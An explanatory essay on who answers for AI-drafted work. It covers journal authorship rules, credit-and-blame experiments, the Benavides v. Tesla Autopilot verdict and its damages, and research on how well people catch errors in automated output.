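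A label can also mislead readers about how much AI did. In US and UK experiments reported in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, people distrusted labelled headlines, even true or human-written ones, because they assumed that AI had done all the work. But *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* reviewed 47 studies, and of the 28 with a usable result on credibility, most found no effect or one that depended on the circumstances. An operator therefore can't assume that a label will reduce readers' trust or show them how much a person did.

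The campaigns that Kunst and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda" are more like the hormone papers than like political speeches. In both cases, an interested organisation has the text written and then looks for someone more credible to sign it. Readers of a supporter's post think they are reading an independent opinion, just as doctors thought they were reading independent experts. A supporter who only approves the message is in much the same position as an academic who signed a finished article.

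### Why journals don't accept AI authors

Medical journals have detailed rules on who answers for a text, partly because of ghostwriting scandals. Many follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four criteria:

- a substantial contribution to the idea or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data;
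- drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
- approval of the final version; and
- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that somebody investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy or integrity.

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, think that a language model can arguably meet the first two ICMJE criteria for authorship. It might produce words of approval, but nobody could hold it to them. It also cannot be accountable, which is why ICMJE excludes AI authors. ICMJE holds humans responsible for any material they used AI to produce.

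The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, takes the same position. COPE (2023) adds that an AI tool cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement because it has no legal status. It holds human authors fully responsible even for the parts that AI wrote, and "liable for any breach of publication ethics". In practice, liability here means sanctions such as retraction, since COPE can't award damages.

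These rules still let an AI system write a whole paper. The second criterion requires drafting or critical review, so a scientist who designed a study, had AI write it up and reviewed the text critically can be the paper's sole author. An academic who only read and signed a finished DesignWrite review would fail the first criterion, because she contributed neither the idea nor the analysis. ICMJE's criteria depend more on who did the thinking and will answer questions about it than on who wrote the sentences.

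Authors must disclose their use of AI even if they have checked everything. ICMJE expanded its guidance on AI in a separate section in January 2026. Under its *Use of AI by Authors*, authors must describe in both the cover letter and the paper how they used AI, and failing to do so can count as misconduct. COPE's revised retraction guidelines list undisclosed AI involvement alongside fictitious authorship as a form of misrepresentation, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

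The rules are harder to apply when AI systems carry out research themselves. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that such agents can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. Their human users must oversee them carefully, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions from other scientists and the public. But a scientist whose agent ran a thousand analyses overnight may be unable to explain why it kept one and discarded the rest, unless she had it record its reasons.

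Mathematicians and AI companies disagree about authorship too. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. A computer can check many proofs, so readers depend less on an author's word that a theorem is true. But they still need someone to answer for a paper that omits an earlier mathematician's work, and OpenAI's practice at least names an organisation that can do so.

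### Less credit for the same blame

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that people who use AI can earn less credit for good results while remaining just as open to blame for bad ones. Deserving credit usually takes effort, talent or sacrifice, and AI reduces how much of these a person needs. But recklessness or negligence is enough to deserve blame, and a person can be as negligent with an AI draft as with her own. They expect this asymmetry to produce "achievement gaps", in which useful work gets done but nobody can claim it as an achievement.

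This describes the shop employee's job well. Nobody praises her for the 199 sound replies she did not write, but a customer may blame her for the one bad reply. But the argument doesn't show that she deserves the blame, because it concerns careless users, and someone with no time to check may not be careless. It also leaves out the credit due for good checking. If she rejected the reply about the weedkiller, she might save a dog without any customer knowing.

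Political speeches suggest that effort is not the only basis for credit. People praise presidents for speeches that others drafted, perhaps because the praise is for the decision to take a position in public.

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) asked 1,802 people in four countries to rate, from 0 to 100, how much credit or blame a fictional character called Robin deserved for a blog post. In different versions of the story, Robin produced the post without AI, with a standard language model, or with a personalised model trained on Robin's own earlier writing, then quickly skimmed it and published it. The post contained either helpful information or harmful disinformation.

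The table gives the difference in points from the version without AI. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Country | Participants | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 448 | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| US | 463 | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | 603 | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

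A programming error spoiled the version without AI for the 288 participants in Singapore. They gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than for using the standard one, but blame did not differ significantly.

Using a standard model reduced Robin's credit in all three countries in the table and did not significantly reduce the blame in any of them. In the UK it increased the blame, which the theory had not predicted. In the UK and the US, the personalised model restored most of the credit, although Robin did no more work on the post itself. Some participants explained that the output was based on Robin's earlier work. In China, the difference in credit between the two models was small and not statistically significant.

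Robin skims the post in every version, so the experiment can't show how people judge someone who checks an AI draft carefully. Earp and colleagues also excluded 30% of the original UK participants, mostly for failing a comprehension check. They collected the data in mid-2023, when far fewer people had used a language model, so the loss of credit and the extra blame in the UK may have changed since.

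### The AI ghostwriter effect

In July 2022, Draxler and colleagues had 30 people each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and upload them to a blog-style website. Participants wrote one card themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose a third from three AI drafts, and received the fourth already written by the AI. They tended to say that the three AI-written cards belonged to the AI, but at most seven of the 30 named it as an author of any given card, and most gave only their own names. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

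Whether participants named the AI as an author depended heavily on the upload form. In the first study, they typed the author's name into an empty box. A second study, with 96 participants, offered a menu that included "AI". For postcards that participants had simply received, the share who named the AI rose from 23% to 74%. Many people in the first study may have left the AI out because they didn't think of crediting software. If so, a platform could get much more disclosure by adding such a menu.

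The second study also gave each participant a postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though AI had written that one too. Of the participants, 79 credited Sasha and 71 credited the AI. Draxler and colleagues report that people credited the AI significantly less often, but their test statistic of 31.9 can't come from these counts. The test they describe can't give a value above 8 when the gap is eight people, and each participant who credited the AI but not Sasha lowers the value further. People may therefore credit human and AI ghostwriters about equally often.

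Scientists have more to lose than someone sending a postcard about a trip nobody had taken, but few of them report using AI. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors submitting manuscripts to medical journals disclosed using it. The summary describes these figures as probably too low. The figures don't measure how many other authors used AI without disclosing it, but a name on a paper is weak evidence that the named person wrote the words.

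### What a human ghostwriter can do

A human ghostwriter can refuse an assignment, warn the client about a mistake and take part of the blame. AI systems can do some of this. When one tool refused to extract quotations for Ars Technica's reporter, he went to another chatbot, as a client might go to another writer. An AI system can also flag a doubtful claim. The shop could have its software mark every reply about pets or poison, but the mark would help only if the employee had time to act on it.

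Human ghostwriters don't always use these powers either. According to Fugh-Berman, when a reviewer objected to a statement that there was no definite causal link between hormone therapy and breast cancer, DesignWrite's ghostwriters defended the statement. Wyeth was paying DesignWrite to promote its products. An AI system has no fee to lose, but its developer or operator can still instruct it to favour a product.

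A human ghostwriter and an AI system differ more once something has gone wrong. Lawyers in the Wyeth litigation could question DesignWrite's staff and read their emails. An AI system may leave a fuller record than a person would, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues want authors to submit their prompts and the resulting text with each article. But an AI system can't lose its job, pay damages or accept part of the blame, as Tenet and Hadley did.

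If the shop had hired a copywriter who invented the claim about dogs, the employee who approved it could have put part of the blame on him. With an AI draft, she is the only person who handled the reply. The shop is more responsible than she is for the copywriter's share of the blame, because it chose to do without him and saved his wages, but her manager may be tempted to give her that share as well as her own.

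## The Tesla Autopilot verdict and the supervising driver

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for a death to a driver and 33% to Tesla, which has appealed. The driver in the case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, was supposed to be watching his car while it steered itself, but he looked down for his phone. The court records show what he knew, what Tesla knew about him and how it could have designed his task differently. Disputes over online accounts have not yet produced records this detailed.

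### The crash in Key Largo

Tesla's Autopilot controlled the car's speed, kept its distance from the car ahead and steered it within its lane. It was a Level 2 system on the engineers' scale of driving automation, so the driver had to keep watching the road and be ready to brake or steer. Most of the facts of the case are in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Beth Bloom, a federal judge in southern Florida, decided which claims could go to trial.

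On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Its cruise control was limited to 45 mph on the two-lane rural road, so he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was on a call with an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with serious injuries.

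The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. About 66 seconds before the crash, a message on the display had warned McGee that the cruise control would not brake. He could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking."

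McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" in three months, one of them on that trip. A driver who ignored Autopilot's warnings to pay attention received a strikeout, which disabled the system until he put the car in park. McGee often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the system.

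### The case against Tesla

Benavides's estate and Angulo argued that Autopilot was defectively designed because it let drivers use it on unsuitable roads and did too little to keep them attentive. According to the owner's manual, the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed McGee to use it on a road with a stop sign. The plaintiffs' experts testified that by 2019, Cadillac's Super Cruise system would not operate outside the conditions it was designed for.

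Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by sensing the force of their hands on the steering wheel. Owners fooled it by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel, according to Marquette Law School's account. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, recommended that six carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions and monitor drivers better, but Tesla did not respond.

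The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of encouraging drivers to trust Autopilot too much. Tesla had said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. Bloom threw out a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation before the trial, as Fortune (2025) reported, so the jury did not decide whether Tesla owed damages for its marketing alone.

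The marketing still mattered to the claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers, because a manufacturer need not warn people about an obvious danger. Tesla argued that everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and that a jury could find this less obvious given the system's name and Musk's claims.

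The evidence that marketing misled McGee himself was thin. Nothing showed that he had seen the video or heard Musk's predictions, though he had probably watched other videos online. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* adds that the court criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for taking some of Musk's statements out of context.

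McGee's own account was more useful to the plaintiffs. He knew it was his job to stop at signs, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. The garden shop's employee may likewise know she has to check each draft and still assume the software would not get something as serious as poison wrong.

### Tesla's defence

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla said no car in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances. The plaintiffs' experts had conceded that disabling Autopilot would not have kept McGee from accelerating, that he might have reached for his phone in any car, and that people without Autopilot had run the same stop sign.

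Under Florida law, however, a defect need only be a substantial cause of an injury, even if it is not the main one. Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent, and that McGee would probably have paid more attention if Tesla had restricted where and how he could use it. Mary Cummings, an expert witness, testified that a remedy Tesla introduced in a later recall would probably have suspended him from using Autopilot that day.

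The 23 strikeouts helped Tesla by making McGee look more reckless than an ordinary driver, but they also helped the plaintiffs by showing that Tesla had evidence of his recklessness and let him continue. Tesla's best argument is that nobody can know whether he would have looked down without Autopilot. But a driver who has to steer can seldom look away from the road for long, so it was reasonable to think that Autopilot made the lapse more likely or more dangerous.

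The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that the verdict punishes innovation. It says Tesla might have limited its liability by leaving out driver assistance altogether, even though such features could save thousands of lives. It also argues that the missing safeguards carry risks of their own. For instance, a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake for something harmless and be hit from behind.

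That is a good reason to be cautious about automatic braking. It is a weaker reason not to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, since Tesla's manual already told drivers to use it only there. Tesla also argued that no 2019 car had every feature the experts wanted, but the plaintiffs only needed to show that one missing safeguard would probably have prevented the crash.

### How the jury divided the damages

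On August 1, 2025, the jury set compensation at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. It then divided the damages by comparative fault.

| | Total compensation | McGee's share (67%) | Tesla's share (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $39.53 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $46.90 million | $23.10 million |
| Together | $129 million | $86.43 million | $42.57 million |

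Tesla does not have to cover McGee's $86.43 million share, because Florida normally makes each party pay only for its own fault. McGee does not owe that amount either, because he had settled with the plaintiffs earlier for an undisclosed sum and was not a defendant at the trial.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million and made up more than four-fifths of it. To award them, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence by Tesla. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so the jury did not reduce them for McGee's fault.

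The jury had no formula for dividing fault, and it did not have to explain why it assigned 67% to the driver. Each percentage point was worth $1.29 million, so Tesla would have owed about $10 million less in compensation if the jury had put the company's share at 25% instead of 33%.

### What a driver would have received

Benavides and Angulo had done nothing wrong, so their own conduct did not reduce their damages. But according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. If McGee had been the one injured, with losses of $10 million, the result would have depended on the state.

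| Rule | Examples | Award to a driver with 67% of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Damages fall in proportion to fault | California, New York | $3.3 million |
| No damages for somebody with more than half the fault | Texas, and Florida since 2023 | Nothing |
| No damages for somebody with any fault | Alabama, North Carolina | Nothing |

Marquette Law School concludes that a driver with this share of fault would collect nothing in most states. Some states set the limit at exactly half. Under the Texas rule, a driver 50% at fault would receive $5 million and one 51% at fault nothing, so a small change in the jury's view can decide whether the driver receives anything.

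These rules weaken a company's incentive to help its users supervise properly. If only inattentive drivers were hurt, Tesla could often avoid paying by persuading a jury that the injured driver was mostly to blame. But injured bystanders can make the company pay for its share of the fault, however small.

### The appeal

Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In a ruling made public on February 20, 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

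Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. On July 9, the Chamber of Commerce and Florida's attorney general backed Tesla, and Alabama and Georgia joined Florida's brief, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no decision had been found by early December 2026.

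Part of the appeal concerns how to calculate the limit on punitive damages, which Florida generally sets at three times the compensation. Bloom started from the full $129 million in compensation, which gives a limit of $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla and its supporters start from Tesla's $42.57 million share, which gives $127.71 million. The Chamber of Commerce argues that under Bloom's method, a company with 1% of the fault for a $1 million loss could have to pay $3 million in punitive damages, 300 times its share of the compensation.

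Tesla also argues that it should pay no punitive damages. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), another case about Autopilot, a Florida appeals court rejected a claim for punitive damages because the system met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers. Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow such decisions unless they think the state's supreme court would disagree. The punitive award is therefore more likely to be overturned than the finding that Tesla was partly at fault.

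Other Autopilot cases may not reach a jury. Electrek counted at least four that Tesla settled between the verdict and February 2026, and Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another in September. Settlements do not give later courts another division of fault to compare with the one in this verdict.

### Criminal charges against the person at the wheel

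Criminal courts have concentrated on the human driver. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway in a Los Angeles suburb with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. A Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected Riad's hand on the wheel, but crash data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter and did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years, but in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

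Rafaela Vasquez was supervising an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Police concluded that Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not identify her as a pedestrian or correctly predict her path. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

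Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Writers on the moral crumple zone often cite her case. Like the shop's employee, she was less free than McGee or Riad to decide how to use the technology, because Uber had designed her job and paid her to do it.

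A criminal court decides whether the defendant is guilty and cannot assign them a share of the guilt, such as 67%. Another party's carelessness usually matters only if it casts doubt on the defendant's guilt or leads the judge to be lenient. Uber's decision to leave Vasquez alone in the car could have reduced her share of the damages in a civil trial, but in her criminal case it could at most help to explain why she avoided prison.

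### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

British law will let some people sit in the driving seat without having to supervise the car. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anybody monitoring it. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to a regulator, which can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation.

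The user keeps some duties, such as insuring the car and making sure that children wear seat belts. If the car issues a "transition demand", the user must take over within the time allowed and is responsible for the driving after that. The immunity covers criminal offences but not compensation. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates people injured by a self-driving car and can then claim against whoever was at fault.

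McGee would not have qualified, because Autopilot needed a driver to watch the road. British law would have treated him as an ordinary driver, however long the system had been steering. The act protects people only when nobody expects them to supervise. It largely leaves unchanged the law for the harder case, in which a machine does most of the driving and a person must catch its mistakes. It does make it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. The government plans to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027, so its division of responsibility is still untested.

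### Applying the verdict to online accounts

Tesla could easily have foreseen McGee's inattention because it had a record of his 23 strikeouts. These showed that he himself had stopped watching, whereas experiments can show only how quickly people in general do. If the shop's approval software kept similar records of the employee's haste, the owner could hardly claim to be surprised that she had missed a mistake.

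Such records help only if the injured person can get them. Electrek reported that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A customer suing the shop would also depend on logs that the shop or its software supplier controls.

Marketing could matter too. If the supplier advertises "replies you can send with confidence" while its terms tell customers to verify every word, the shop could compare this to a system called Autopilot whose manual says never to depend on it. In December 2025, a California judge ruled that Tesla's use of the name in its marketing was misleading, and Tesla has since dropped it. But buyers who say marketing misled them don't always succeed. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that a federal appeals court dismantled a class action over Tesla's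 claims about self-driving.

The two cases are most alike in the design of the checking task. A hand on the wheel shows that a driver is present, and a click shows that an employee is, but neither shows that the person is paying attention. Tesla could have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The shop's supplier could stop employees from approving a reply about pets or poison until they had opened the product label, and could suspend quick approvals after several careless ones. A warning that the employee can dismiss with another click would be about as weak a safeguard as Autopilot's strikeout, which McGee could clear by parking.

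McGee had about 11 seconds to look up, whereas a draft reply can sit for an hour without becoming more dangerous. The shop's position is therefore worse than Tesla's in one respect, because the shop could give its employee more time. An AI agent that posts or buys things while its operator watches is more like the car.

The legal basis also differs, because Benavides and Angulo sued over physical injuries under product liability law, which is much less useful to someone who has lost only money or reputation. Courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable for the book's errors.

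Software may get less protection than a book. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed where they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The owner of the sick dog might therefore have a stronger claim over an approval screen that encouraged haste than over the false sentence about weedkiller. But Tesla designed both the car and the system that monitored its driver, whereas the shop, not the supplier, decided how fast its employee had to work. If the shop had turned off a slower setting on the screen, the supplier could blame the shop more convincingly than Tesla could blame McGee.

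## How well people check automated work

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested how well people catch a machine's errors, first in flight simulators and more recently with doctors who check AI advice. People usually catch some errors and miss others, but the share they catch varies enormously with the task, so knowing that a person reviewed something doesn't tell you much about how safe it is.

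### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency is a failure to check the machine's work, whereas automation bias affects how a person uses the machine's advice. The garden shop's employee might read the draft about the weedkiller, remember the label's warning about pets, and approve the draft anyway because the software is usually right. More time could help her if she is complacent, but it would help less if she already knows about the warning and trusts the software over it.

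Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. Suppose the shop's software highlights risky drafts in red. If it fails to highlight a dangerous draft and the employee overlooks the danger, she makes an error of omission. If it recommends a dangerous draft and she approves it with the label in front of her, she makes an error of commission. Complacency can contribute to both, so experiments can't always separate its effects from those of automation bias.

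### The first experiments

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported an experiment in which people flew a simulated aircraft. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, while for others it alternated between high and low. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for the other group.

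People detected an automated system's failures efficiently when monitoring it was their only task, whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to depend partly on having other work to do. This is encouraging for a reviewer with no other duties, though a false statement in text is harder to recognise than an abnormal gauge reading.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who did not. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design. Eighty students each responded to 100 events in a simulated flight, and half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid recommended the wrong action, and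 students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though the researchers had warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. An organisation can therefore be right to introduce an automated system even though it makes people worse at noticing certain problems.

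The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its recommendations were correct when 94% were. Excessive trust in the aid is therefore a poor explanation of their errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation can't show which caused the other.

### Experienced readers and wrong advice

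*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested professionals, who have more training and more at stake than students in a laboratory. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, breaks down the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

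| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. But the comparison is with images on which the suggestion helped, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. The radiologists also knew they were in a study, and no hospital would keep a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 images.

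Experience protected people more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked aneurysms that were not there. On the scans with these false alarms, inexperienced readers gave an all-clear 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers gave an all-clear 63.3% of the time in both cases. Three readers per group is too few to establish that experts are immune.

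### Doctors checking what language models write

In the experiment closest to the garden shop's account, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, including four with serious errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One draft treated a child's signs of a life-threatening complication of diabetes as a stomach bug, and only five doctors caught the error. For each faulty reply, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

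Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each bad draft unedited, but at least 65% left the error in, so some must have edited the draft and still missed the error. A log showing that the shop's employee had changed a reply would therefore not prove that she had checked its facts. Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who wrote replies from scratch, so we can't tell from their study how many of these errors the doctors would have made on their own.

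Doctors at work are more selective than these results suggest. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they were offered. They may have rejected the rest for their tone or length, so the low rate doesn't show that they caught the dangerous drafts.

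Human review can also work very well. According to *For the record*, a paper on software that writes up medical consultations, it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. People who edit such notes expect mistakes, and a misheard word often looks wrong. According to the same paper, omissions may be much harder to spot, because the reader has to think of something that isn't there. In one simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note, 54 times as long as the shop's employee spends on a reply.

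AI advice can make doctors' diagnoses more accurate on average and still mislead them in particular cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease. Each doctor first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change the original answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

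Doctors were much more likely to give up a right answer when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one. They kept their answer 92% of the time when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but only 34.8% of the time (8 of 23 cases) when they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which wrong answers looked well supported, so those answers may simply have been more plausible. The doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the shop's employee sees the software's draft first and has no answer of her own to defend.

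Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Doctors who had taken a course in using AI were free to consult a language model's recommendations. Those offered recommendations with deliberate errors scored about 14 percentage points lower than those offered error-free ones.

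A doctor working with an AI system does not necessarily do better than the system alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several trials of this. In one from 2026, by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better ones than the AI made alone.

### A company that doubled its output

Experiments last for hours and have people check work with far more errors than a useful product would make. The best evidence from months of real work comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews) per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By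 then AI was writing about 90% of them.

Over the same period, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Each human reviewer had roughly twice as many changes to handle. The typical reviewer wrote no more comments than before but approved about twice as many changes without comment. The share of changes that AI reviewers checked rose from about 19% to about 84%.

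The share of the company's changes that were reverts (changes that cancel an earlier one) fell slightly. It would probably have risen if human review had been preventing many serious errors. This is the strongest evidence that an organisation can cut back human checking without an obvious loss. The developers also do not seem to have approved AI code simply because a machine had written it. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size.

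But the share of changes that are reverted can miss many faults. Nobody can revert a fault until somebody notices it, and programmers often repair faulty code with a new change instead. Some defects only make the software harder to maintain, which may take years to matter. The share can also fall while the total number of reverts grows. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while changes rose 1.8 times. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that the data cannot rule out slower harm. An equivalent measure for the shop would be the share of replies it later withdrew, which would omit every wrong answer that no customer had complained about.

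Review has also declined outside that company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code collections from AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, but the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors labelled "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

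### How many errors get through

A reviewer's catch rate alone doesn't determine how much harm reaches the public, because the number of errors in the drafts matters too. To find the number that get through, multiply the number of drafts by the share that are harmful, then by the share of harmful drafts that the reviewer misses. For the shop's 200 drafts a day, with invented rates:

| Harmful drafts | Reviewer catches | Harmful drafts a day | Stopped by her | Published |
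|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 30% | 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.2% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The employee performs worst in the last row, yet customers are safest there. She lets through about a quarter as many harmful replies as the careful reviewer in the first row, because the software makes a tenth as many errors. She stops only one harmful reply every 12 or 13 working days, and without her the number published would rise from 0.32 to just 0.4 a day.

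She also has to work longer for each harmful reply she stops. At five seconds a draft, each one takes about 14 minutes of work in the second row and about three and a half hours in the third. If she slowed down to two minutes a draft and caught 70% of the better software's errors, each catch would take nearly 24 hours of work. That much work may be justified if the error could kill a dog, but hardly if it is a wrong opening time.

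The shop may also be tempted to publish more as its software improves. At 2,000 replies a day and the rates in the last row, 3.2 harmful replies would get through each day, more than in any row of the table. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the total volume of changes grew 3.1 times, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

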